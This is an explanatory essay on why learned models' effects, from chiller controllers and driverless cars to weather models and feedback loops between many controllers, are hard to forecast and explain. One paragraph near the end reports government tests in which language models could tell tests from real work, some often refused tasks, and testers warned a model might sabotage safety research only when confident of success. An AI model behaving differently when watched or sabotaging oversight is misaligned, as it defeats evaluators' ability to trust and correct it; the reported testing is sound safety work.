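# Why the large-scale effects of learned models are hard to predict and explain, and what that means for investigating accidents

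## What a learned model is and why its effects are hard to explain

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour is determined by numbers, called parameters, that an automatic procedure adjusts to reduce some measure of error. The most common kind today is the neural network, which is made of many simple arithmetic units. People choose the data, the error measure and the general structure of the program, but nobody writes the rule that the finished program follows. Engineers use learned models to recognise obstacles for cars, set temperatures in cooling plants and, increasingly, do office and programming work using a computer's tools.

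Such a model is opaque. A person can see what goes in and what comes out, and perhaps every parameter as well, without understanding why the system behaves as it does. This makes it hard to forecast what the model will do, or to find out why it did something harmful. In 2016, after two crashes of Tesla cars, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* already reported that engineers cannot easily take a neural network apart, which makes unintended behaviour hard to predict and failures hard to explain. It added that finding the cause of a given error is "hard (though not impossible)".

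### How training works

A cooling plant is a good first example because it is small and its engineers described it in detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested on a university campus and in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites use chillers, which are large refrigerating machines, to cool the water that cools the air.

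Every five minutes, BCOOLER's neural network receives 50 sensor readings (temperatures, water flows, which machines are on) and 12 settings that the plant might adopt next, such as a target water temperature for each chiller. It predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that have to stay within limits. A hand-written search program feeds the network up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discards those predicted to breach a limit, and usually sends the plant the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power use.

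Training starts from random parameters. The procedure gives the network a past example, compares its predictions with what the sensors went on to record, and squares and averages the differences. The result is the error, L. It then works out, for each parameter, how fast L would rise if that parameter grew a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and every parameter moves a small step against it:

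$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the full set of parameters and η is the step size (0.001 in BCOOLER, with a common refinement that rescales the step for each parameter). The computer repeats this update, a method called gradient descent, until the error stops falling. A month of operation yields about 10,000 examples. The team retrained the network every day on all the data collected so far, so the controller changed slightly from day to day.

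In other designs, the network controls the plant more directly. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes four chillers serving nine buildings at an Australian university, where the network selects the water flow rates itself instead of scoring settings that a search program proposes.

### Why reading the parameters does not give the rule

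Before BCOOLER, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations ran each plant. An engineer who wants to know why that program held the water at some temperature can look for the line that sets it, but BCOOLER's network has no such line. The layer sizes that Luo and colleagues give imply more than 800,000 parameters in a single network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of these parameters, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. Someone with the parameters could repeat the whole calculation by hand and get the same answer, but the arithmetic wouldn't explain that answer to a cooling engineer. A weight of 0.31 between two units doesn't correspond to anything the engineer has a name for, and its effect depends on the other weights.

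The data do not determine a single set of parameters either. Luo and colleagues trained ten networks of identical shape on the same records, each from a different random start, and got ten different sets of parameters, all acceptable solutions to the same training problem. They used the spread of the networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

A network has internal representations, which are patterns of numerical activity that hold information about its input, its situation or its next action. These patterns often extend over many units. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out a similar problem in neuroscience, where examining the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain a computation. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what the representations are and how they produce the output.

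A low error also doesn't show what a network relies on. BCOOLER's early training data came from the old rule-based program, which was fully deterministic, and as a result many settings stayed the same throughout the records. Networks trained on these data often predicted well from the sensor readings alone and ignored the settings completely. This is harmless if the network is only used for forecasting, but it makes the network useless for control. The search program chooses between settings by comparing the predictions for each, and a network that ignores the settings gives the same prediction for all of them.

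Luo and colleagues caught the fault by changing one input at a time. For example, they took a recorded moment when two chillers were running, changed the input to show only one, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected from experience of the plant. They built a test from a few dozen such relationships and used the score on it, rather than the squared error, as the main criterion for deploying a new model. To fix the fault, they cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. Later they trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which was more varied, although the old program had left roughly ten times as much data. They accepted that the squared error sometimes got worse during this work.

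### The inner gap and the outer gap

An investigator's understanding may have two separate gaps. The inner gap is between a model's internal representations and its behaviour. An investigator may not know what inside the network led to one setting and not another. The outer gap is between the model's behaviour and its system-level effects, meaning outcomes in the world that a model produces together with other machines, people and surroundings, such as a crash, an overheated clinic or a swing in electricity demand.

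An odd command from the chiller trials shows why the two need separate treatment. The supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, measured by a master sensor. But each chiller used its own sensor to control its water temperature, and one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master. With a target of 45°F, that chiller delivered water that measured 43°F on the master sensor, colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the target to 47°F, which brought the master reading to the 45°F limit, although the command looked like a breach of it.

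Suppose interpretability had fully succeeded here, and an investigator could identify the internal representation of the two-degree offset and trace it through to the command. The investigator would then know how the model produced the command, but not whether the water was cold enough, because that depends on which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read high, the building got water at 45°F, as intended. If the master sensor read low, the water was really at 47°F, and the records would show a plant within its limit. To find out which, someone has to measure the water temperature at the pipe with a thermometer.

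The effect of a command can also change while the model stays the same, for reasons an investigator will not find in the model's parameters. Luo and colleagues plot readings from a set of chiller sensors that jump when the sensors are recalibrated. After such a recalibration, the old 47°F target would overshoot until new data had corrected the network. Scale and biofilm foul the chillers over months and years. The building's management system could alter a command before passing it to the equipment, and engineers made several revisions during the trial to the software that relays the commands.

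The outer gap can also close while the inner one stays open, because a system's effects can be measured without looking inside its network. Luo and colleagues let BCOOLER and the old program run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. But the cumulative savings at one site grew during the trial, and the team could only suggest possible reasons: better predictions from more data, software fixes, or autumn weather that left more room for saving. They had no time to test variants of the controller against each other. It is also unclear how far the savings would carry over to other buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments,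 not a broad and durable rollout.

### Kinds of opacity, and what removes them

A learned model can be opaque for several reasons, and these call for different remedies. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three: a company or state keeps the model's workings secret, the people affected lack the technical training to understand them, or the mathematics is on too large a scale for even an expert to follow.

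Courts and regulators that can demand documents deal well with secrecy, because they can obtain source code, parameters, training data and logs. They can also help with missing expertise by appointing experts or making the developer's engineers testify. An order achieves little when the obstacle is scale and complexity, because the developer lacks the needed understanding too. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes the European Union's data protection regulation, in effect since May 2018, as containing a right to an explanation of automated decisions. She also notes that the teams behind medical neural networks often cannot give reasons for the networks' outputs. Such a right can oblige a company to look for an explanation but cannot guarantee that there is one to give.

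Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even experts can lack. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular execution, including the hardware and data it used. Creel illustrates run transparency with a balloon-carried telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data in a way that studying the program text would not reveal.

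In the chiller case, structural transparency mostly requires getting the code for the search program, the limits and the network's layout, and paying competent people to read it. Run transparency depends on whether anyone kept that day's sensor readings and parameters. Investigators with legal power can seize those records if they exist, but if nobody kept them, research can seldom recover them. Functional transparency is unusual for learned models because they involve two algorithms. The one-line formula above describes the learning procedure, but nobody can state the procedure that the network ended up with, and only research can provide that description.

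Creel argues that each form of transparency can be present without the others. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, by contrast, expected that breaking a computation into acceptable steps would make the whole intelligible. Creel's counterexample is a neural network small enough for someone to trace every unit's response to an image. That person could use the trace to predict the classification, but still not know why the network got the image right or how much each unit contributed. An investigator with a perfect trace of the minute before an accident would be in the same position.

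### The black box

People often call learned models black boxes, meaning that nobody can see how they work. The phrase also names the flight recorder, a device for keeping evidence. According to *black box* (2020), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, both senses go back to electronic devices in literally black housings. By 1949 engineers at Bell were using the phrase for anything they could describe by electrical measurements at its terminals without knowing the physics inside, in their case a transistor. Flight recorders got the name because they were also boxed electronics, and the entry quotes a newspaper using it in January 1961, after a collision over New York.

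Cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in machines and animals, developed a general theory of sealed devices. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby imagines an engineer who can apply any input to a closed box and watch its outputs. In one of his cases, a secret bomb-sight has gone wrong, and someone must decide, without opening it, whether to repair or scrap it. The engineer has only a timed list of input and output states, which Ashby calls the protocol, and everything that can be known about the box comes from reworking that list. The modern counterpart is the interface log, a timestamped record of what passed into and out of a model and between the parts of the surrounding system.

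Ashby also shows how such a list can mislead. He records the angle of a swinging pendulum every quarter of a second. On one pass, 10° is followed by −24°. But when he holds the pendulum still at 10° and lets go, the next reading is +3°. The readings seem inconsistent until he adds the pendulum's speed as a variable. A log of BCOOLER's commands and the resulting water temperatures would look just as inconsistent to someone who did not know that a technician had recalibrated a sensor halfway through.

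Unlike Ashby's box, which is shut, a learned model is open to its owner, who can read every number in it but can't tell what the numbers mean just by reading them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that the insides were impossible to understand, until researchers such as Chris Olah began studying them systematically.

### Are people, drugs and large machines any clearer?

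One may reply that we often live with opacity. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions have many transparency problems, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. In the chiller trials, for example, the facility managers could look at a situation and say at once whether something was wrong, but they had never had to list their rules. Putting those rules into usable form took long discussions and produced 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the readings, some of which conflicted so badly that no permitted setting remained.

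Doctors also gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Drug trials, like the alternating days at the chiller plants, measure an effect without requiring anyone to know the mechanism. Large hand-written programs can also be hard to understand. Creel describes climate models that have accumulated local fixes not motivated by theory, and two standard cosmology packages whose coding errors went unnoticed until scientists compared the packages' results.

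Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reply in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. For an investigation, the second premise looks weaker. A driver's inability to report exactly why she braked late is no reason to throw away evidence that a machine could have provided. The comparison with humans does count against forbidding a learned model until its mechanism is fully known, since few drugs or professions would pass that test.

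A learned model can provide evidence that people, drugs and most machines cannot. Its parameters are stored in a file, so if someone saved that file, an investigator can have an exact copy of the model that was running at the time of the accident. If the model is retrained daily, a copy from the following week is a different model. The investigator can rerun the saved copy on the recorded inputs as often as needed. BCOOLER made a partly random choice about 5% of the time, so a single rerun would not show what it tended to do. The investigator can also record the model's internal states. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists the ability to record every neuron's response to as many inputs as one likes as the first advantage over brain research, and describes recordings over millions of inputs as not unusual.

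These advantages help mainly with the inner gap. An investigator can copy the network, but not the chiller with the scale that was in its pipes that summer, or the people who were in the building. Exact copying also has a drawback, because a fault in one copy is present in all the others.

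## Forecasting what one model will do in a physical system

Being able to copy a model exactly helps in forecasting its behaviour before people rely on it. A hundred cars running the same model gather evidence about it a hundred times as fast as one car would. The simplest kind of forecast requires only running the system many times, counting the failures, and calculating how high the true failure rate could still be.

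### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, a tester wants to know how large p could be before the run would count as implausible luck. By convention the line is at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

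$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 days without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than about 1% of days. Lowering that limit to about 0.5% takes another 300 days without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To bring the ceiling down to that rate, a fleet would have to drive

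$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even this is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a ceiling, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that their rate is below a ceiling. Kalra and Paddock still concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries.

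Engineers knew of this limit long before driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND report mentions neither of two aerospace papers that made the point almost 25 years earlier. In the same discussion, Koopman (2025) called the report dated and pointed to later work on what can invalidate such calculations.

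One weak point is the assumption that trials are independent. BCOOLER sent a command every five minutes on alternate days for three months, or about 13,000 commands at each site. If every one had been faultless, the formula would put the failure rate below 1 in 4,300. But commands sent close together share the same weather, the same sensor errors and the same version of the network. The roughly 1,000 commands sent in a mild week therefore give very little evidence about how the system would perform in a hot one.

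### The driverless record so far

Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis has almost reached the report's mileage figure. The company reports over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

During those miles, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck and killed by an oncoming car, according to *Data*, a news report on the company's Phoenix service. The collision may reveal little about the driving software, but a fair comparison has to include it because the American figure of 1.09 also counts deaths regardless of fault. A fleet with the national death rate would have about three deaths on average over 270 million miles, and would have one or none about one time in five by chance. The mileage is therefore not yet enough to show,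 at 95% confidence, that the cars kill less often than human drivers. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, since it covers rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's mileage is mostly urban.

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo's figures up to March 2026 imply three instead of about 50. Three is a small number, but even if only eight such crashes were expected, there would be three or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the reduction is real if the human benchmark is fair.

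The company chose that benchmark, so an outside check matters. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). To make the two comparable, IIHS first had to account for bumps that driverless operators must report but ordinary drivers never mention to anyone. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 such incidents to the police.

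Differences between cities matter more to a forecast than the average. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Someone forecasting the rate in another city could defend quite different numbers. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage, and outsiders can't calculate their crash rates without it.

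Road mileage also measures the whole vehicle, not just the learned model. Understanding AI reviewed an earlier batch of 45 serious Waymo crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault began when a wheel came off.

All of this evidence was collected after release. Waymo describes the road data as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness by a separate method. An assessor who has to decide before release needs other evidence, usually a score on recorded data that the engineers kept out of training.

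### Two models with the same test score

A model's score on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training, can leave open how the model will behave in a physical system. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another, so which one the engineers get depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

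Researchers trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only choices such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, with inputs designed to probe behaviour that matters in practice. In every field, models with matching scores on held-out data behaved differently on these tests.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the wrong rule predicts well on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did help predict the diagnosis, so retraining the network on the same pictures would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, two training runs may produce a sound model and a faulty one with the same score.

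An invented example from cooling makes the problem concrete. Two models predict a building's cooling demand, in arbitrary units, from the outdoor temperature x in degrees Celsius:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x-20)$$

$$g(x) = f(x) - 2\max(0,\; x-35)$$

| Outdoor temperature | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 5 | 5 |
| 35°C | 15 | 15 |
| 38°C | 18 | 12 |
| 42°C | 22 | 8 |

The two models give identical predictions up to 35°C. Above that, the second term of g takes effect, and g's prediction falls by one unit per degree. At 42°C, f predicts 42 − 20 = 22 and g predicts 22 − 2 × 7 = 8, so a plant that followed g would shut machines down in a heatwave. If the building's records contain no day above 35°C, the models have the same error on every recorded day, and ten thousand more days at or below 35°C would not distinguish them.

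After 3,000 mild days without a failure, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate on mild days below 0.1% for both f and g, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

Training ten networks, as the BCOOLER team did, might help. If some resemble f and others resemble g, their predictions at 42°C will be far apart, and the controller can treat that disagreement as a warning. The controller will get no such warning if all ten bend downwards, because their wrong predictions will agree.

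An assessor can tell the two models apart by using knowledge from outside the records. Any cooling engineer expects a hotter day to need more cooling, so an assessor can feed both models 42°C and see immediately that g fails. The one-input-at-a-time checks on BCOOLER worked this way. Such checks catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and they require an expert who knows roughly what the right answer is.

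### Weather models and storms outside their training data

No observations of a record-breaking storm exist before it happens, so a model's forecast of one can't be checked in advance. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing a model on past storms after removing all similar storms from its training data.

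The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast several days long. The training data covered 1979 to 2015. Lower pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone means a stronger storm, so the researchers removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. Since a model might do worse simply because it had less training data, they also trained a control version on data from which they had removed the same number of samples at random, while keeping the strong storms. They trained each version from five random starts.

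The team tested each version on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 of about Category 5, the strongest class, with central pressures below 970 hectopascals. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. In the version trained without strong storms, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980. Having less training data did not cause this, because the control did about as well as the version with all the data. When the version trained without strong storms was started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

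In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. The version trained without strong storms forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and a forecaster would have seen nothing in its output to indicate that the forecast was unreliable.

The standard checks did not reveal the defect. All three versions scored about the same on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones, and forecast the paths of strong cyclones about equally well. Sun and colleagues also tried a check from physics. In a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances the effects of the Earth's rotation and of the air's circular motion. Near the centre of the storm, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so the check would not have helped an assessor identify the version that worked.

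An assessor who has only the usual scores is in the same position here as with f and g. This case is not strictly underspecification, though, because the versions learned from different data.

More encouragingly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast some of that basin's strongest storms, apparently by drawing on what it had learned from other basins. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures did not help, which they attribute to the different forces that drive those storms. Whether a case lies outside a model's experience therefore seems to depend on the physics of the event, and comparing only places or pressure readings can mislead. The experiment covered one model and one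 kind of weather. The team expect other models to share the weakness but present this as speculation.

Newer weather models have done well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms and found improvements in several respects. Two models in operational use beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, live since June 2025, that forecasts a storm's path as accurately as the best global models do a day closer to the event, and forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models do.

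These results are compatible with the PNAS experiment, which withheld strong storms from training, because the newer models trained on data that included them. The live system also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. A good model can still fail on other kinds of rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but failed on the few storms that turned abruptly.

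An assessor can list the conditions in the training data and compare them with those expected in use to find where a good test score stops being informative. This doesn't require inspecting the network's internals. Making the list requires access to the data and some judgment about which past events are physically alike.

### Trying a controller on real buildings

A building's operator can switch off its cooling controller. The BCOOLER trials depended on this because Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant and had to test on the plants themselves. The old rule-based program controlled the equipment by default, and BCOOLER took control only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old program if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also turn BCOOLER off by hand.

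Under these arrangements the trials produced the savings of 9% and 13%, and some behaviour the team had not planned for. A chiller could not start or stop more than once in two hours, but the network's horizon was only 15 minutes, so the team used a hand-written rule to decide how many chillers to run. The network also failed to learn how the pumps in the cooling-tower circuit affected energy use, even though these pumps draw a lot of power.

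Other surprises were welcome. The old program kept the cooling towers' target temperature fixed. BCOOLER usually set it lower, which used more energy in the towers but saved even more in the chillers.

BCOOLER stayed within its limits about as often as the old program did. Both broke some limits because these were tighter than the plant could meet, and the engineers then loosened them. The compliance rate from such a trial is hard to use as a forecast because it depends on limits that the engineers were still revising.

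The savings were larger on cool days with little demand, and smaller when the weather was hot and the building needed a lot of cooling. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a controller has few choices when equipment is running near full capacity. Both trials took place as the seasons changed, one from 19 July to 1 November 2021, and the varied weather made the team more confident about the rest of the year. But the smaller savings in hot weather are a reason for caution about high summer, when a wrong command would also do the most harm. Savings at an ordinary plant might be larger than in the trials, because engineers had tuned the old program before the comparison.

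There is little later field evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, still bases its case for learned control in commercial cooling on these two trials. It excludes Google's better-known data-centre system until a public primary source shows that a learned controller, and not just a learned prediction, ran the cooling there. However, Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one that controlled those data centres.

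### Simulation and staged release

A simulator would let an assessor test in January how a controller would handle a 42°C day. Engineers can build physics-based models of buildings, but Luo and colleagues note that the effort is hard to justify for an older building that doesn't already have one.

A simulated test can also mislead when the simulator differs from the real plant. A simulator with perfectly accurate sensors would have marked BCOOLER's 47°F command as a breach of the 45°F limit, because it would have lacked the two-degree sensor error that explained the command. An assessor should therefore check the simulator against recorded days before relying on its results for other days, and should trust those results less the more conditions differ from the recorded ones.

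Simulation is most useful when the tester uses it to search for dangerous outcomes. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting weather that would turn it towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. They used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to adjust the starting weather instead of the forecasting model's parameters. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Similar searches worked for four other hurricanes. Such a search gives emergency planners a plausible disaster to prepare for, but it cannot show how likely the disaster is, and it may exploit an error in the forecasting model. Synthetic storms could also serve as training data. For this purpose, Sun and colleagues favour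 storms from physics-based models, which would obey physical constraints. They note that generative AI models have not yet produced realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

The last step before full use is to release the system in stages, to a few cars or one building at first. The 3/n rule helps to set the length of a stage: if the assessor worries about a fault that occurs once in 1,000 trials, a stage of 3,000 trials has a 95% chance of revealing it. However, a staged release reveals a fault only after people have experienced it. A cooling plant's operator can accept an hour of warm water, but a car company can't plan to learn from deaths, so it has to watch for milder events that might precede a fatal one.

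Waymo scaled back its freeway service on that kind of evidence. *Data* reports that in May 2026 it paused freeway driving in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal records showed no Phoenix crash connected with freeway construction. Staged release works best when a company can return to an earlier stage this easily. However, the early stages cannot reveal problems that arise only once many copies of a model affect the same surroundings.

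### Has looking inside improved the forecasts?

In the invented cooling example, f and g are both tiny neural networks, since max(0, ·) is among the most common functions that a network's units apply. Anyone reading g's parameters would find a second unit that switches on at 35°C with a weight of −2. If they also had the engineer's knowledge that demand ought to rise, they could forecast the failure before the first hot day.

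Supporters of interpretability hope to do something similar for networks of realistic size. They have good reason to try, because behavioural tests only sample conditions that somebody thought of, while a model's parameters determine its response to every condition.

So far, the successes in forecasting have come from methods other than interpretability. Luo and colleagues changed their network's inputs and found that it ignored its settings, and Sun and colleagues found their network's weakness by controlling what it was trained on. In a convincing test of interpretability, one team would forecast a model's behaviour in use with access to its internals, another would forecast it from observed behaviour and training data alone, and both forecasts would be scored against what happened. Neither of these groups ran such a comparison, nor did D'Amour and colleagues.

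The case for knowing how a model works internally is strongest where the model can tell a test from real use. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of three Anthropic language models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The tests found no sabotage of safety research, although two of the models often refused certain tasks. When prompted, the models could reliably distinguish the tests from ordinary work. The results limit estimates of the sabotage rate only for situations like the tests, and AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

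Reading a model's internal states might reveal a difference between tested and untested behaviour that doesn't show in its outputs. That is still a hope, and Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits did not warn of the 2026 incidents involving its models. Sun and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a weather model can extrapolate to unseen extremes. It seems fair to put the same burden on anyone who claims that a model's internals can be used to forecast what tests miss.

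## Forecasting what many models do together

Testing a model in one car or one building shows how it behaves while its surroundings stay much the same. When thousands of copies run at once, their combined actions change the surroundings that each copy responds to, so a model that is safe when run alone can become unsafe.

### A loop that no single controller contains

An invented electricity market shows how this can happen. Suppose a controller in each building cuts the load by 0.5 kilowatts (kW) for every cent that the price rises above normal, and adds 0.5 kW for every cent that it falls below. The price also depends on demand, and each kW of change in load moves it by 0.0004 cents. If the price rises by one cent, the response of a single building pushes it back down by

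$$0.5 \times 0.0004 = 0.0002 \text{ cents}$$

Engineers call this product the loop gain. It is the fraction of a disturbance that comes back after one trip round the loop, from price to load and back to price. When N buildings respond to the same price, the gain is g = 0.0002N, and a deviation x from the normal price follows

$$x_{t+1} = -g\,x_t$$

The table starts from a price 10 cents above normal.

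| Step | Deviation with 1,000 buildings (cents) | Deviation with 6,000 buildings (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 1 | −2 | −12 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +14.4 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −17.28 |

With 1,000 buildings, the gain is 0.2 and the disturbance dies out. Above 5,000 buildings, the gain exceeds 1 and the swings grow. With 6,000, the gain is 1.2, so each swing is 20% larger than the one before. In a real market, the swings would stop growing once the buildings had no more load to cut, but they would already be large, since 6,000 buildings respond to a 10-cent rise by cutting their combined load by 30,000 kW.

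Inspecting any one controller would not reveal the difference, because the rule is the same in both columns. A long trial in one building would not reveal it either, because that building's response to a 10-cent rise moves the price by 0.002 cents, too little to notice.

A forecaster can still find the danger by multiplying three numbers, but different organisations may hold them. The developer can measure how strongly one controller responds, and the grid operator can estimate how demand affects the price. Counting the buildings with similar controllers may require sales records from several vendors.

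Timing matters too. Suppose half the buildings respond on even steps and half on odd steps, and each holds its load steady in between. The deviation then follows

$$x_{t+1} = -\tfrac{g}{2}\,(x_t + x_{t-1})$$

and disturbances die out for any gain below 2. The 6,000 buildings would be stable without any change to the rule in their controllers.

### When a model changes its own training data

Learned models can add a slower loop, because engineers retrain them on data that the models have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it predicts that the customer is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

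They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest expected error ℓ on data Z produced under the previous model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\; \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or parameters change. The curvature, γ, is how steeply the error must rise on either side of its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. Repeated retraining therefore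 settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The ratio εβ/γ corresponds to the loop gain. Suppose the buildings respond to a forecast price θ instead of the current one, and engineers retrain the forecaster on the resulting price, 30 − g(θ − 20) cents. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1 and ε equals g, so the ratio equals g. With 1,000 buildings, successive forecasts are 30, 28, 28.4 and 28.32 cents, and they settle near 28.3. With 6,000, they are 30, 18, 32.4 and 15.12 cents, and the swings keep growing.

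When ε is at least γ/β, retraining sometimes fails to settle. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the model's prediction reaches one half. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

A stable model may also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a setting that meets the condition above, but where retraining settles on the model with the highest error on the data it produces.

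Later work has widened the choice of training methods. Some methods in the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) combine the results of several earlier training rounds instead of using only the last, which helps the model settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update the model continually converge to stability, provided their average error over time comes to match that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

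A forecaster's main difficulty is finding ε for a real market or city. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the developer doesn't know how the data will respond, and that the response doesn't change over time. Their experiment used real credit records but simulated applicants' reactions. Their equation also includes only one model, but if several companies retrain models that affect the same market, each company's data depend on the others' models too.

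### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the American S&P 500 share index, fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. People had written most of the trading programs involved by hand, so the crash is a precedent for failures of learned models rather than an example of one.

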